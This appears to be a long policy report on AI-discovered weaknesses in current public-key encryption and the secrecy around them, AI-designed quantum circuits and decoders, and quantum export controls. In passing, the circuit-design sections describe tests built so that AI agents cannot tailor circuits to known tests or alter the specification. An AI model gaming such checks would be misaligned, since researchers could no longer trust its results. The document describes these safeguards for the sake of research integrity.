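Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI later wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. They have not given the dates. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google had nearly stopped its cryptography research in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. According to the same report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all paused at the NSA's request. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a claim that the agency also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit future work to a small team that coordinates with it. The NSA has since disputed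 the reports of a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

On the last weekend of November, rumours spread online that someone had found a polynomial-time method for factoring (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). With such a method, an attacker's work would grow only as a fixed power of the key's length, so even much longer RSA keys might give little protection. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase responded that it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate threat.

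The same weekend, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group, the panel of 21 cryptographers that would assess the lattice papers. The group advises on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected and plan for resilience. Its members work in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany, France and the United States, and they serve in a personal capacity. Weis said the group was independent and "not an Anthropic group". Otto notes that it has not explained how it chooses incidents or whether it has any formal authority.

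Anthropic sent the lattice papers to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. This came close to coordinated disclosure, because outside experts had time to study the results and could publish their assessment on the same day as the papers. But the group assessed only those papers, so its verdict is not evidence about the unpublished findings. Soghoian understands that the people who know about those findings are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke.

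### The statements of December

On 2 December, the White House's cyber office, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not consider this an immediate and widespread threat but urged industry and government to upgrade quickly.

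The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency's guidance lists several methods for operators to find and remove, including some that secure websites, sign software or protect cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not call any of these methods broken. For systems that cannot change yet, it suggested larger versions of older schemes, such as 3,072-bit RSA. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) explains in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the push surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new.

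Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's guidance the same day. Their two-sentence statement, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), gives no reason for the hurry. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on social media that the company had received a briefing on something that was "a big deal", and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

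Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell almost 14% on 3 December, to its lowest price since August 2024, before recovering to a loss of just over 8% (AFP, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, The Korea Times, 2026). The encryption warning was probably not the only cause, since analysts also pointed to investors' existing nervousness and expected rises in interest rates.

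Late that day, NIST (2026) wrote in a brief note that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that NIST appears to be referring to the published lattice papers, and that it did not address the private findings or name any algorithm. NIST is also reviewing how long the older standards will remain adequate and plans to publish earlier dates for retiring them, so its dates of 2030 and 2035 may not last.

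Anthropic and OpenAI gave the fullest account on 5 December. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", that they saw no immediate threat to the public, and that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and they are withholding their methods. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

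They also wrote that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, though some early coverage had linked the two. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the NSA's push as following Anthropic's disclosures about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*, connected the events in the headline. The confusion could do harm, because a reader who thought the warning was about lattices might delay the upgrade the agencies were asking for. Matishak and Martin noticed on the first day that the NSA had referred to several companies and left the lattice standards in place.

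### What outsiders can infer

The safest inference is that the weaknesses affect public-key cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI recommend post-quantum schemes because these use different mathematics. Such schemes replace RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography but not AES, so the weaknesses almost certainly affect at least one of the three they replace.

The attack probably also runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA described the new threat as existing "alongside" the concerns about quantum computing. That would be an odd, though not impossible, way to describe a faster quantum attack.

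Outsiders have tried to identify the scheme. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, suspects an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Valsorda bases this on the list of methods in the NSA's guidance. That is weak evidence, because the NSA had not approved any of those methods for national security systems. Its earlier rules already required 384-bit curves.

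Schneier later wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, and noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Designers expect an attack on P-256 to take about 2¹²⁸ steps, and cryptographers may call the curve broken if any method takes far fewer. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years for an attack of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but two weeks for one of 2⁸⁰. Even if the rumour is true, it therefore gives little idea of the danger.

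The NSA's advice to use larger RSA keys as a stopgap is evidence against the most alarming rumour. If someone had found a way to factor numbers in which the work grew as the cube of the key's length, moving from 2,048-bit to 3,072-bit keys would make an attack only about 3.4 times harder, and the larger key would be nearly useless as a stopgap. However, officials may have repeated old advice so as not to reveal what they knew.

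The new migration dates are better evidence of how seriously the companies take the findings, since doing several years of work in a few months is expensive. Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, also moved its deadline to 2027. But Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and calls the problem a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, also found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. These accounts are compatible if the weaknesses are real but still some way from a usable attack, and the companies expect better models to make one possible.

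### The arguments over secrecy

Supporters of restricted disclosure want to give defenders time. Nobody can withdraw an attack once it is published, and the encryption that protects most of the world's payments and messages would remain exposed to it for years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considers encryption a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. He thinks the government should decide who sees what, and when.

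Anthropic and OpenAI also cite the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to let researchers keep looking for weaknesses, but it also limits the case for secrecy, because adversaries who can make the same discoveries will not need the published method. Her argument fits best with delaying publication briefly to give defenders a head start while research continues.

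The length of that head start is uncertain. One of Reuters' sources mentions estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. A model of equal ability might not find the same attack immediately, since success also depends on computing budgets, the choice of target and luck. But two American companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that others could too.

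Soghoian mainly objects that secrecy causes panic, and that carrying out a major upgrade in a panic is expensive. He fears a rush like the one to fix computers' date handling before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Hurried changes can also take important systems offline. He particularly criticizes NIST's silence, because NIST is responsible for the civilian standards. Users have had to rely on the NSA for technical information, although many cryptographers distrust the agency.

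Secrecy also leaves other countries uninformed. Their banks and governments use the same public-key schemes, but Anthropic and OpenAI mention reporting the weaknesses only to the US government. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, responded to the warning by urging organisations with sensitive data to move faster and most others to take a "measured approach". It is not public whether his agency knows more than the warning disclosed. One source told Reuters that some cryptographers from outside the United States could lose access to their own results if the US government classified those results.

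Naming the scheme would help administrators. If the secret weakness is in elliptic curves, the hybrids that most browsers use are a weaker safeguard than administrators think. If it is in RSA, administrators should first replace the older systems that use one RSA key for years. The opposing argument is that organisations have to replace both schemes anyway, so most would follow much the same plan even if they didn't know which one was weak.

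The companies could reveal more without publishing an attack. Babbush and colleagues kept their quantum circuits secret but published a cryptographic proof that they had them. An AI company could similarly name the affected scheme, state roughly what resources an attack would need and let independent cryptographers confirm the claim. Rivals would then know where to look, but they can already infer much of this from the rumours about P-256 and Prince's advice about RSA and elliptic curves. Withholding the method is still easy to defend, but withholding the scheme's name becomes harder to justify as more hints about it leak.

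### The NSA as code-breaker and protector

The NSA breaks foreign codes and also protects the US government's own. A newly found weakness is useful for both jobs, but the protectors want everyone to stop using the weak scheme, while the code-breakers benefit if their targets keep using it. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders can never tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

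Much of the distrust stems from Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted and NIST standardised in 2006. Computers use such generators to make secret keys. This one has two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. It produces output based on the point sQ, where s is a secret number, and uses sP to make the next secret number. If the person who chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ, they can multiply sQ by e to get sP and predict everything the generator will produce next.

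Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. NIST advised against using the generator in 2013, after documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST had published the generator as an ordinary standard, so the affair damaged confidence in both agencies.

The NSA's conduct in December 2026 is more reassuring in one respect, because by urging people to abandon weak encryption it gave up some of its own opportunities to read their messages. But Reuters' sources say the agency is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant AI findings in code-breaking and require AI company staff to hold US security clearances for sensitive work. A first look would give the NSA's code-breakers time to use a weakness before defenders heard of it, unless the rule also required the agency to tell NIST and CISA at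 once.

It is unclear whether these proposals would be formal rules or who would enforce them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limiting researchers' ability to find vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. For now, the companies and the NSA appear to decide between themselves what to make public.

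### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal flaws it knows about. The White House published the charter for this process in 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, and other agencies then have five working days to respond. A board that includes the intelligence agencies and the Treasury, State and Commerce departments weighs the harm attackers could do against the flaw's value for spying and policing. It also considers the effects on companies and allies. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the maker, who can write a patch.

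That last step does not work for a mathematical weakness, which has no single maker and no patch. Soghoian doubts that the process covers attacks on mathematics. The charter does mention NSA-approved cryptographic functions, but it puts the NSA in charge of submitting flaws in them. The board also has no power over a private company that knows about a weakness and wants to publish it.

Soghoian considers the process tilted towards secrecy. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, which seems to contradict him, but that figure does not show how dangerous the other flaws were or how long the agency used the disclosed ones first. The NSA exploited one flaw in Windows for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the attack in 2017. Criminals and foreign states then used it worldwide, including in the WannaCry attack that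 disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had been able to release a patch a month before the leak, but if an attack on RSA leaked, defenders would still have years of work to do.

Only government officials sit on the board. Soghoian argues that people outside the national security agencies should help decide whether to keep such weaknesses secret. For encryption, that would mean giving NIST and independent cryptographers a formal role and setting a date by which a weakness becomes public unless the board extends the secrecy. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has suitable expertise, but it can only advise.

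### A secret from the 1970s

The government has kept a cryptanalytic discovery secret before. In the early 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the main US cipher before AES. By 1974, its designers knew of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis.

The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes inside the cipher. Many ciphers mix in the key by flipping each message bit where the key has a 1. If the messages are 1010 and 0110, they differ in the first two places. With the key 0111, they become 1101 and 0001, which differ in the same places because the key flips the same bits in both messages. Later steps of the cipher turn some differences into others more often than chance would, and those patterns let the attacker work out the key.

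IBM strengthened the Data Encryption Standard against differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept its reasons secret, because explaining them would have revealed a method of attack that worked on many other ciphers. The secret lasted about 16 years, until the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that the company had known about it and kept it secret.

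The secrecy did little harm to users of DES, since the cipher already resisted the attack, but it harmed others. In 1987, the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, and Biham and Shamir later used the attack to break its eight-round version with at most a couple of thousand chosen messages. IBM and the NSA also left parts of DES's design unexplained, so many outsiders suspected for years that it had a hidden weakness.

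The case for secrecy is much weaker in 2026. IBM had fixed the cipher before people used it, while the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are in encryption that people use now. More people can also repeat the discovery, because a capable model can do much of the work that once required a rare specialist. Even in the 1970s, outsiders sometimes rediscovered secret work. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, devised a scheme equivalent to RSA in 1973, and three academics in the United States published it independently four years later. If the findings of 2026 stay secret for about as long, attackers could rediscover them before most governments reach their 2035 deadlines.

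## How far AI and quantum computing speed each other up

Since 2024, AI systems have improved the software that corrects errors in quantum computers and the circuits that these computers would run, including circuits for Shor's algorithm. Many policy papers predict that quantum computers will also speed up AI, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Decoding errors in time

A decoder infers errors from checks on neighbouring qubits, but different errors can produce the same check results. In a simplified code, five qubits in a row are either all 0 or all 1, and four checks compare neighbours. If only the check between the second and third qubits finds a disagreement, either the first two qubits flipped or the last three did. With a 1% chance of a flip per qubit, the first explanation has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 and the second about 1 in a million. The decoder therefore flips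 the first two back. In about one in a hundred such cases, the last three had actually flipped, so the correction leaves all five flipped, which is a logical error.

Real codes are harder to decode because they must also catch phase flips, the checks can give wrong results, and errors on nearby qubits often occur together. The standard method, called matching, looks for the most likely way to pair up the checks that signal errors, but is only approximate. A neural network can instead learn a particular machine's error patterns from examples.

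In 2024, Google introduced AlphaQubit, a neural-network decoder built much like a language model. According to the review *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), each step up in code size cut logical errors by a factor of 2.18 with AlphaQubit and 2.04 with an advanced matching decoder. Over ten steps, that difference would make AlphaQubit's error rate roughly half that of the matching decoder, although the statistical uncertainty allows a reduction of anywhere from a fifth to two thirds.

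However, AlphaQubit took about 24 microseconds to decode one correction cycle, and a superconducting machine completes a cycle in about one microsecond. Some gates have to wait until the decoder has caught up, and more data arrive during each wait. If the decoder starts one cycle behind, the first wait lasts 24 microseconds. Another 24 cycles pass in that time, so the second wait lasts 576 microseconds. The fifth lasts about eight seconds, and the tenth about two years.

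Researchers have since tried several ways to make neural decoders faster. *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Real-Time Quantum Error Correction* (2025) replaces AlphaQubit's design, whose workload grows as the fourth power of the code distance, with one that needs less computation. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) divides the data into time windows that separate processors can decode at once. Google's successor, AlphaQubit 2, comes in a full version and a smaller, faster one, which Senior, Edlich and colleagues tested mainly on simulated errors in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (2025).

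| Decoder | Tested on | Code distance | Decoding time per cycle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaQubit, 2024 | Recorded hardware data | 5 | 24 microseconds | Errors fall 2.18-fold per step in code size |
| AlphaQubit 2, full version, 2025 | Simulation | 23 | Under 100 microseconds | 7.3 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per cycle |
| AlphaQubit 2, fast version, 2025 | Simulation | 11 | Under 1 microsecond | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ errors per cycle |
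| Neural decoder on a programmable chip, 2026 | Live superconducting processor | 3 | 0.124 microseconds | About the same as decoding afterwards |

The simulations assume better hardware than Google had at the time. Even so, the fast version's error rate at distance 11 is almost four billion times higher than Gidney's factoring design allows. The fast version keeps up with the data, but Senior and colleagues report that each answer takes up to 500 microseconds. Gidney assumes that the control system reacts within 10 microseconds.

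The last decoder in the table, from *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026), does run quickly. The whole loop of measuring, decoding and correcting takes 0.55 microseconds, but the code has only 17 physical qubits. AI may also help design faster decoder chips. Ivezic (2026) reports in *AI Chip Design* that IBM's AI agents cut one decoder's estimated delay 52-fold for $26.

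For superconducting machines, nobody has yet shown a neural decoder that is fast and accurate enough at the sizes needed to break encryption. Neutral-atom machines take about a millisecond per cycle, so the full version of AlphaQubit 2 is already fast enough for them.

### Circuits designed by AI agents

AI agents can improve a circuit by trial and error if a program can check each attempt quickly. An ordinary computer cannot check a general quantum circuit with more than about 40 qubits. But *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the parts of many quantum algorithms that use the most resources are plain arithmetic. An arithmetic circuit turns each ordinary input into one ordinary output, apart from a change of phase, so an ordinary computer can test it one input at a time. The test program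 derives its inputs from a hash of the circuit file, which stops an agent from tailoring a circuit to known tests. If a circuit passes 10,240 tests without a failure, it almost certainly works on at least 99% of inputs.

Code-breaking circuits were an early target for improvement with AI. When Babbush and colleagues withheld their elliptic-curve circuits in March 2026, they published their test program along with the proof that the circuits existed. A public competition called ecdsa.fail soon reused the program to score circuits for adding two points on Bitcoin's curve, the step the attack repeats most. More than 100 people took part, most without a background in quantum computing, and they used AI coding agents to cut the number of Toffoli gates by roughly half.

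Gidney, who worked on the withheld circuits, writes on his blog that such secrets are hard to keep because elliptic-curve circuits use the same adders, multipliers and table lookups as other quantum circuits. Four months earlier, his team had published a more compact way to multiply in a paper on an optimisation algorithm, and anyone who read both papers could combine them. Research on useful quantum applications therefore makes code-breaking easier, even when nobody intends it to.

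Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, gave Claude eight circuit-design tasks. In seven, it found circuits with fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published ones. The eighth was modular inversion, a form of division used in elliptic-curve attacks. For example, 3 × 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so 5 is the inverse of 3. Leftover intermediate values would disturb the interference that a quantum computation relies on, and the circuit cannot simply erase them, so it has to record its steps and then undo them. Claude's design saves qubits by working out many of those steps from the numbers that remain instead of storing them. Lin (2026), in *Claude proposes new quantum circuits*, a report for the Taiwanese site Yam News, says the elliptic-curve task took about 53 hours, with only occasional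 human prompts.

Li and colleagues used a language model to help reorganise Gidney's whole circuit for RSA-2048. Gidney's version does a separate table lookup for each of about 20,000 small primes, while theirs lets up to 24 primes share a lookup. This cut the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates, a rough measure of the total resources needed, by 70%.

All of that saving is in gates. The circuit from the AI-assisted search that uses the fewest resources overall needs 2,433 logical qubits, compared with 1,691 for Gidney's equivalent. The search's smallest circuit needs 1,306, compared with 1,323 for Gidney's smallest under the same rules. The search has therefore made an attack on RSA-2048 much shorter, but it has hardly reduced the number of reliable qubits that the first code-breaking machine would need.

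Random tests would miss some faults. Overflows in Li's circuits, for example, occur about once in ten billion runs, so his team had to rule them out mathematically. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, took this further with teams of agents running Google's Gemini 4. A researcher specifies in Lean, a proof-checking language, what a program must do and how to count the resources it uses. The agents then write the program and a proof, and a separate checker rejects any submission that alters the original statement.

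Shirobokov's team measured the resources a computation needs by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of T gates, another resource-intensive kind of gate. This measure fell 290-fold for computing an arcsine, which helps load numbers into a quantum computer. It fell about 12-fold for a simulation relevant to nuclear fusion, eightfold for one in photochemistry and 2.5-fold for one of an enzyme that breaks down drugs.

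Other groups use AI on error correction itself. Rashid's *Understanding Quantum Computing and Its Policy Implications* (2026) describes a team in Germany that found new error-correcting codes with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026), a language model designs circuits that prepare logical qubits in codes of up to distance 14. The method does not yet cover magic states, which Toffoli gates use up. Researchers also use machine learning to control the hardware, for example to adjust the pulses that operate the qubits.

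People still have to write the test that defines success, and a flawed test would reward flawed circuits. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026), an agent helps by drafting the test with a researcher and then trying it on deliberately broken solutions before the search begins.

### Factories, refrigerators and helium

Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) suggests that practical quantum computers could arrive sooner because of such improvements. That is plausible, but a better circuit still needs a machine to run it. IBM's quantum processors work in refrigerators at about 15 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. AI cannot produce helium-3, which many of these refrigerators need and which Rashid warns is becoming scarcer as companies build more quantum computers. Even when AI suggests a better chip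 design, engineers have to make the chip, cool it, wire it up and measure it before they know whether the design works, and AI cannot make a factory process run in half the time.

The best measure of AI's effect on research comes from AI development. METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main benchmark, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

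METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's figure measures how quickly one company's models improve, so it does not apply directly to physics laboratories. Circuit design resembles the tasks METR measured because it has a precise goal and a program can score the result, but building hardware has neither advantage.

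Suppose that a code-breaking machine takes d years of design and f years of fabrication and testing, one after the other. If AI makes the design work s times faster, the total is

d/s + f

If a hypothetical quantum computer took three years to design and seven to fabricate, doubling the speed of design would shorten the project from 10 years to 8.5, and even instant design would leave seven. A better design can save more time than a faster design process if it needs less hardware. Gidney's 2025 design for breaking RSA-2048, for example, cut the number of physical qubits needed about twentyfold. AI could find another saving of that size, but so far it has mostly reduced the number of gates.

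### What quantum computers might do for AI

AI models spend most of their computing time on linear algebra, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. In 2009, Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations. Under favourable conditions, its running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. The state of 40 qubits has about a trillion amplitudes, so in principle 40 qubits could hold all the numbers in a very large language model.

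The difficulty is getting the numbers in and out. Loading a trillion numbers would take nearly 12 days, even at an optimistic rate of one per microsecond. The computer would have to load them again for every run, because measurement destroys the state. Each measurement also gives only one position in the list. The algorithm is therefore useful mainly when a short formula generates the data and the user wants only a summary, such as an average. Khattar and colleagues list table lookups among the steps that use the most computing resources in the best quantum chemistry algorithms, and those tables are tiny compared with an AI training set.

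A second obstacle is that ordinary computers can sometimes achieve a similar speedup. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary method. Two years later, Ewin Tang found an algorithm for ordinary computers whose running time also grows very slowly with the amount of data. The quantum algorithm needed the data stored in a form that lets a computer quickly pick entries with probabilities proportional to their squares, and Tang showed that an ordinary computer can use the same arrangement.

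For example, to multiply the lists (3, 4) and (1, 2) entry by entry and add the results, a computer would normally calculate 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. It can instead pick the first position with probability 9/25 or the second with probability 16/25. It then divides the second list's entry at that position by the first list's and multiplies by 25, which gives 8.33 or 12.5. The average over many picks approaches 11. The number of picks needed depends on how accurate the answer must be, not on the length of the lists, so the method also works for lists with billions of entries.

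Tang and others later matched several more quantum machine-learning algorithms in this way. Their methods work when a few patterns explain most of the data, as with people's taste in films. They do not match the 2009 algorithm in every case or affect the advantage of Shor's algorithm.

Some researchers train quantum circuits like neural networks, adjusting the settings step by step based on how much each small change improves the result. In many such circuits, this effect shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, a problem called a barren plateau. If the effect at 50 qubits is about 2⁻²⁵, telling it apart from zero takes about 2⁵⁰ measurements. At a million measurements a second, that is 36 years for a single setting. Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that ordinary computers can simulate many of the designs that provably avoid barren plateaus, which would remove the reason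 to use a quantum computer for them.

Quantum computers can also sample from probability distributions that ordinary computers cannot practically reproduce, as in the IBM and Chicago experiment. Such samples might help train models that generate text or images, but nobody has shown that these distributions resemble those found in ordinary data.

Grover's search is the general quantum tool for optimisation, and it needs only the square root of the usual number of steps. Suppose a quantum computer takes 10 milliseconds to test one option and an ordinary chip takes a microsecond. The quantum computer would be faster than 10,000 such chips working together only on searches that last longer than about 12 days. Shirobokov and colleagues found better ways to run Grover's search in parallel, but the largest gain was a factor of 2.57.

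Simulating chemistry is the most promising way for quantum computers to help AI. A molecule takes little data to describe, and the useful answer may be a single number, such as its energy, so getting data into and out of the quantum computer is less of a problem. Methods that run on ordinary computers are often inaccurate when many electrons strongly affect one another. Accurate quantum results for such molecules could be used to train an AI model, which could then make quick predictions for similar molecules.

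Quantum computers that can do this are still far away. Even after the AI agents' improvements, each run of the fusion simulation needs 4,338 logical qubits and about 100 billion T gates, and the full calculation takes 500 runs. Shirobokov's team expects early error-corrected machines to manage about a million operations. A training set also needs many examples, and a machine that took a day per molecule would produce only 365 a year.

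### The claim that general AI needs quantum computing

Mauritz Kop, a legal scholar who studies quantum technology, expects a much closer connection. In *Quantum Event Horizon*, an essay on the European Commission's Futurium website, he writes that many experts believe artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will require quantum computing. He expects "quantum-AI agents within 3 to 5 years", with abilities that include breaking today's encryption, and calls for an international agency to oversee them. Rashid claims only that quantum computers could increase AI's power to analyse vast amounts of data.

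AI's progress so far suggests that it doesn't need quantum computing. The systems that refuted long-standing conjectures and found weaknesses in encryption run on ordinary chips. In 2026, the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve a problem in quantum physics that he had chosen because it looked too hard computationally. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how Claude solved it within about a month. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI research from accelerating further over the next year.

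Kop does not name the experts behind his claim, but it could still prove right if ordinary chips reach a limit or someone invents a quantum algorithm that avoids the loading problem. Quantum computers already have a proven advantage in learning from quantum data, such as the output of certain physics experiments. However, language models learn mainly from text and code, which are not quantum data.

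The forecast that agents will combine AI and quantum computing within a few years is already true in a weak sense. IBM and Amazon rent out quantum computers over the internet, and an AI agent can send them a program as easily as a person can. But the agent gains very little, because quantum computers in 2026 can do very little. To break encryption this way, an agent would need a quantum computer capable of breaking codes, which is unlikely to exist before 2030.

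Quantum computers will probably be able to break elliptic-curve cryptography before they can supply useful chemistry data to AI. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 90 million Toffoli gates, while Shirobokov's team estimates that many of the most promising scientific uses need between a billion and a million billion operations. Governments can therefore wait to write rules for quantum-enhanced AI until machines large enough for those uses are much closer.

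Officials have less time to respond to AI's effect on quantum computing, because each more efficient circuit or better decoder may bring forward the date when quantum computers can break current encryption. Those who set migration deadlines from published resource estimates should expect the estimates to keep falling and review the deadlines each time one falls.

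## Restricting access to quantum computers and to the most capable AI models

While organisations replace their encryption, governments can try to delay people who would break the old encryption by restricting sales of quantum computers and their parts, remote use of the machines, and access to the most capable AI models. Customs officers can stop equipment at a border, but only the company that runs an online service can check who is using it.

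### The US thresholds of 2024

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) began requiring a licence to export advanced quantum computers. Whether a machine needs one depends on how many working, connected and fully controlled physical qubits it has, and on the average error rate of its controlled-NOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1.

Assessing a quantum computer requires both its number of qubits and its error rate. A small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to scale up than a large one with poor qubits, but a large machine can tolerate more errors because it has more qubits for correcting them. The error rate that triggers the licence requirement therefore rises with the number of qubits. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if its gates make at most one error in 10,000 operations. For machines with 100 to 199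 qubits, the threshold is one error in 1,000. The Bureau reasons that the tolerable error rate levels off at about one in 100 for machines with around 2,000 qubits.

Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and makes about eight errors in 10,000 two-qubit operations. On those figures it falls outside the thresholds, but the same machine with two more qubits would need a licence. Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 has about 26,000 times as many qubits as the smallest machine the rule covers. The rule is therefore meant to slow rivals long before they can break codes. Two researchers at the International Institute for Strategic Studies call this "anticipatory containment", according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026).

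Parts, materials, software and know-how need licences too. For example, the rule covers refrigerators that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero for more than 48 hours. The Bureau based this limit on products already on sale. Basic research mostly uses weaker refrigerators, while developers of larger quantum computers buy the strongest ones, although the Bureau concedes the distinction is not clear-cut.

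Officials normally refuse licences for exports to China, Russia and other countries of concern, and approve them for close partners. Exporters need no individual licence for a country that has adopted equivalent controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) presents this exception as a way to encourage other governments to adopt such controls.

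The Bureau made a larger concession on foreign scientists. US law usually treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Temporary residents earn more than half of US degrees in quantum fields, and the Bureau concluded that requiring licences for staff from countries of concern would be "devastating" to progress. *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers* (Zhang, 2024) explains that employers can hire these staff without a licence but have to report each year on their access to the technology. The Bureau can still require a licence for a particular person if a report raises concerns.

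### How the allies followed

Western countries used to agree on such lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control forum in which every member has a veto. Russia has blocked updates since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so governments wrote their own lists, including Spain in 2023 and France in early 2024. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven EU countries that did so and notes that the lists could differ in wording, legal form and coverage.

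Buyers could exploit differences between countries' export controls. After Britain refused an export licence for equipment from Oxford Instruments, the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences reportedly bought dilution refrigerators from Bluefors in Finland, where controls were not yet fully in force.

By late 2026, that gap is much smaller. An EU-wide list that covers quantum computers took effect in late 2025, and Britain has aligned its rules with it. According to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, a general EU authorisation lets companies send most listed items to eight close partners, including the United States and Japan, without separate licences. A paper from Europe's quantum industry calls for adding South Korea and issuing licences faster, but Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Export Controls* that the paper has no data on how long licences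 take.

The White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), an order President Trump issued in June 2026, directs officials to harmonise export controls with allies while "not unduly impacting quantum innovation" at home. It also gives the Energy Department until 19 December 2026 to set up a national centre for measuring the performance of quantum computers. The centre would help with enforcement, because exporters normally classify their own products and a threshold based on error rates depends on honest measurement.

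### Refrigerators, helium and lasers

Export controls work best on a part that every buyer needs and few companies make. Quantum computing has several such choke points, but most affect only some kinds of machine.

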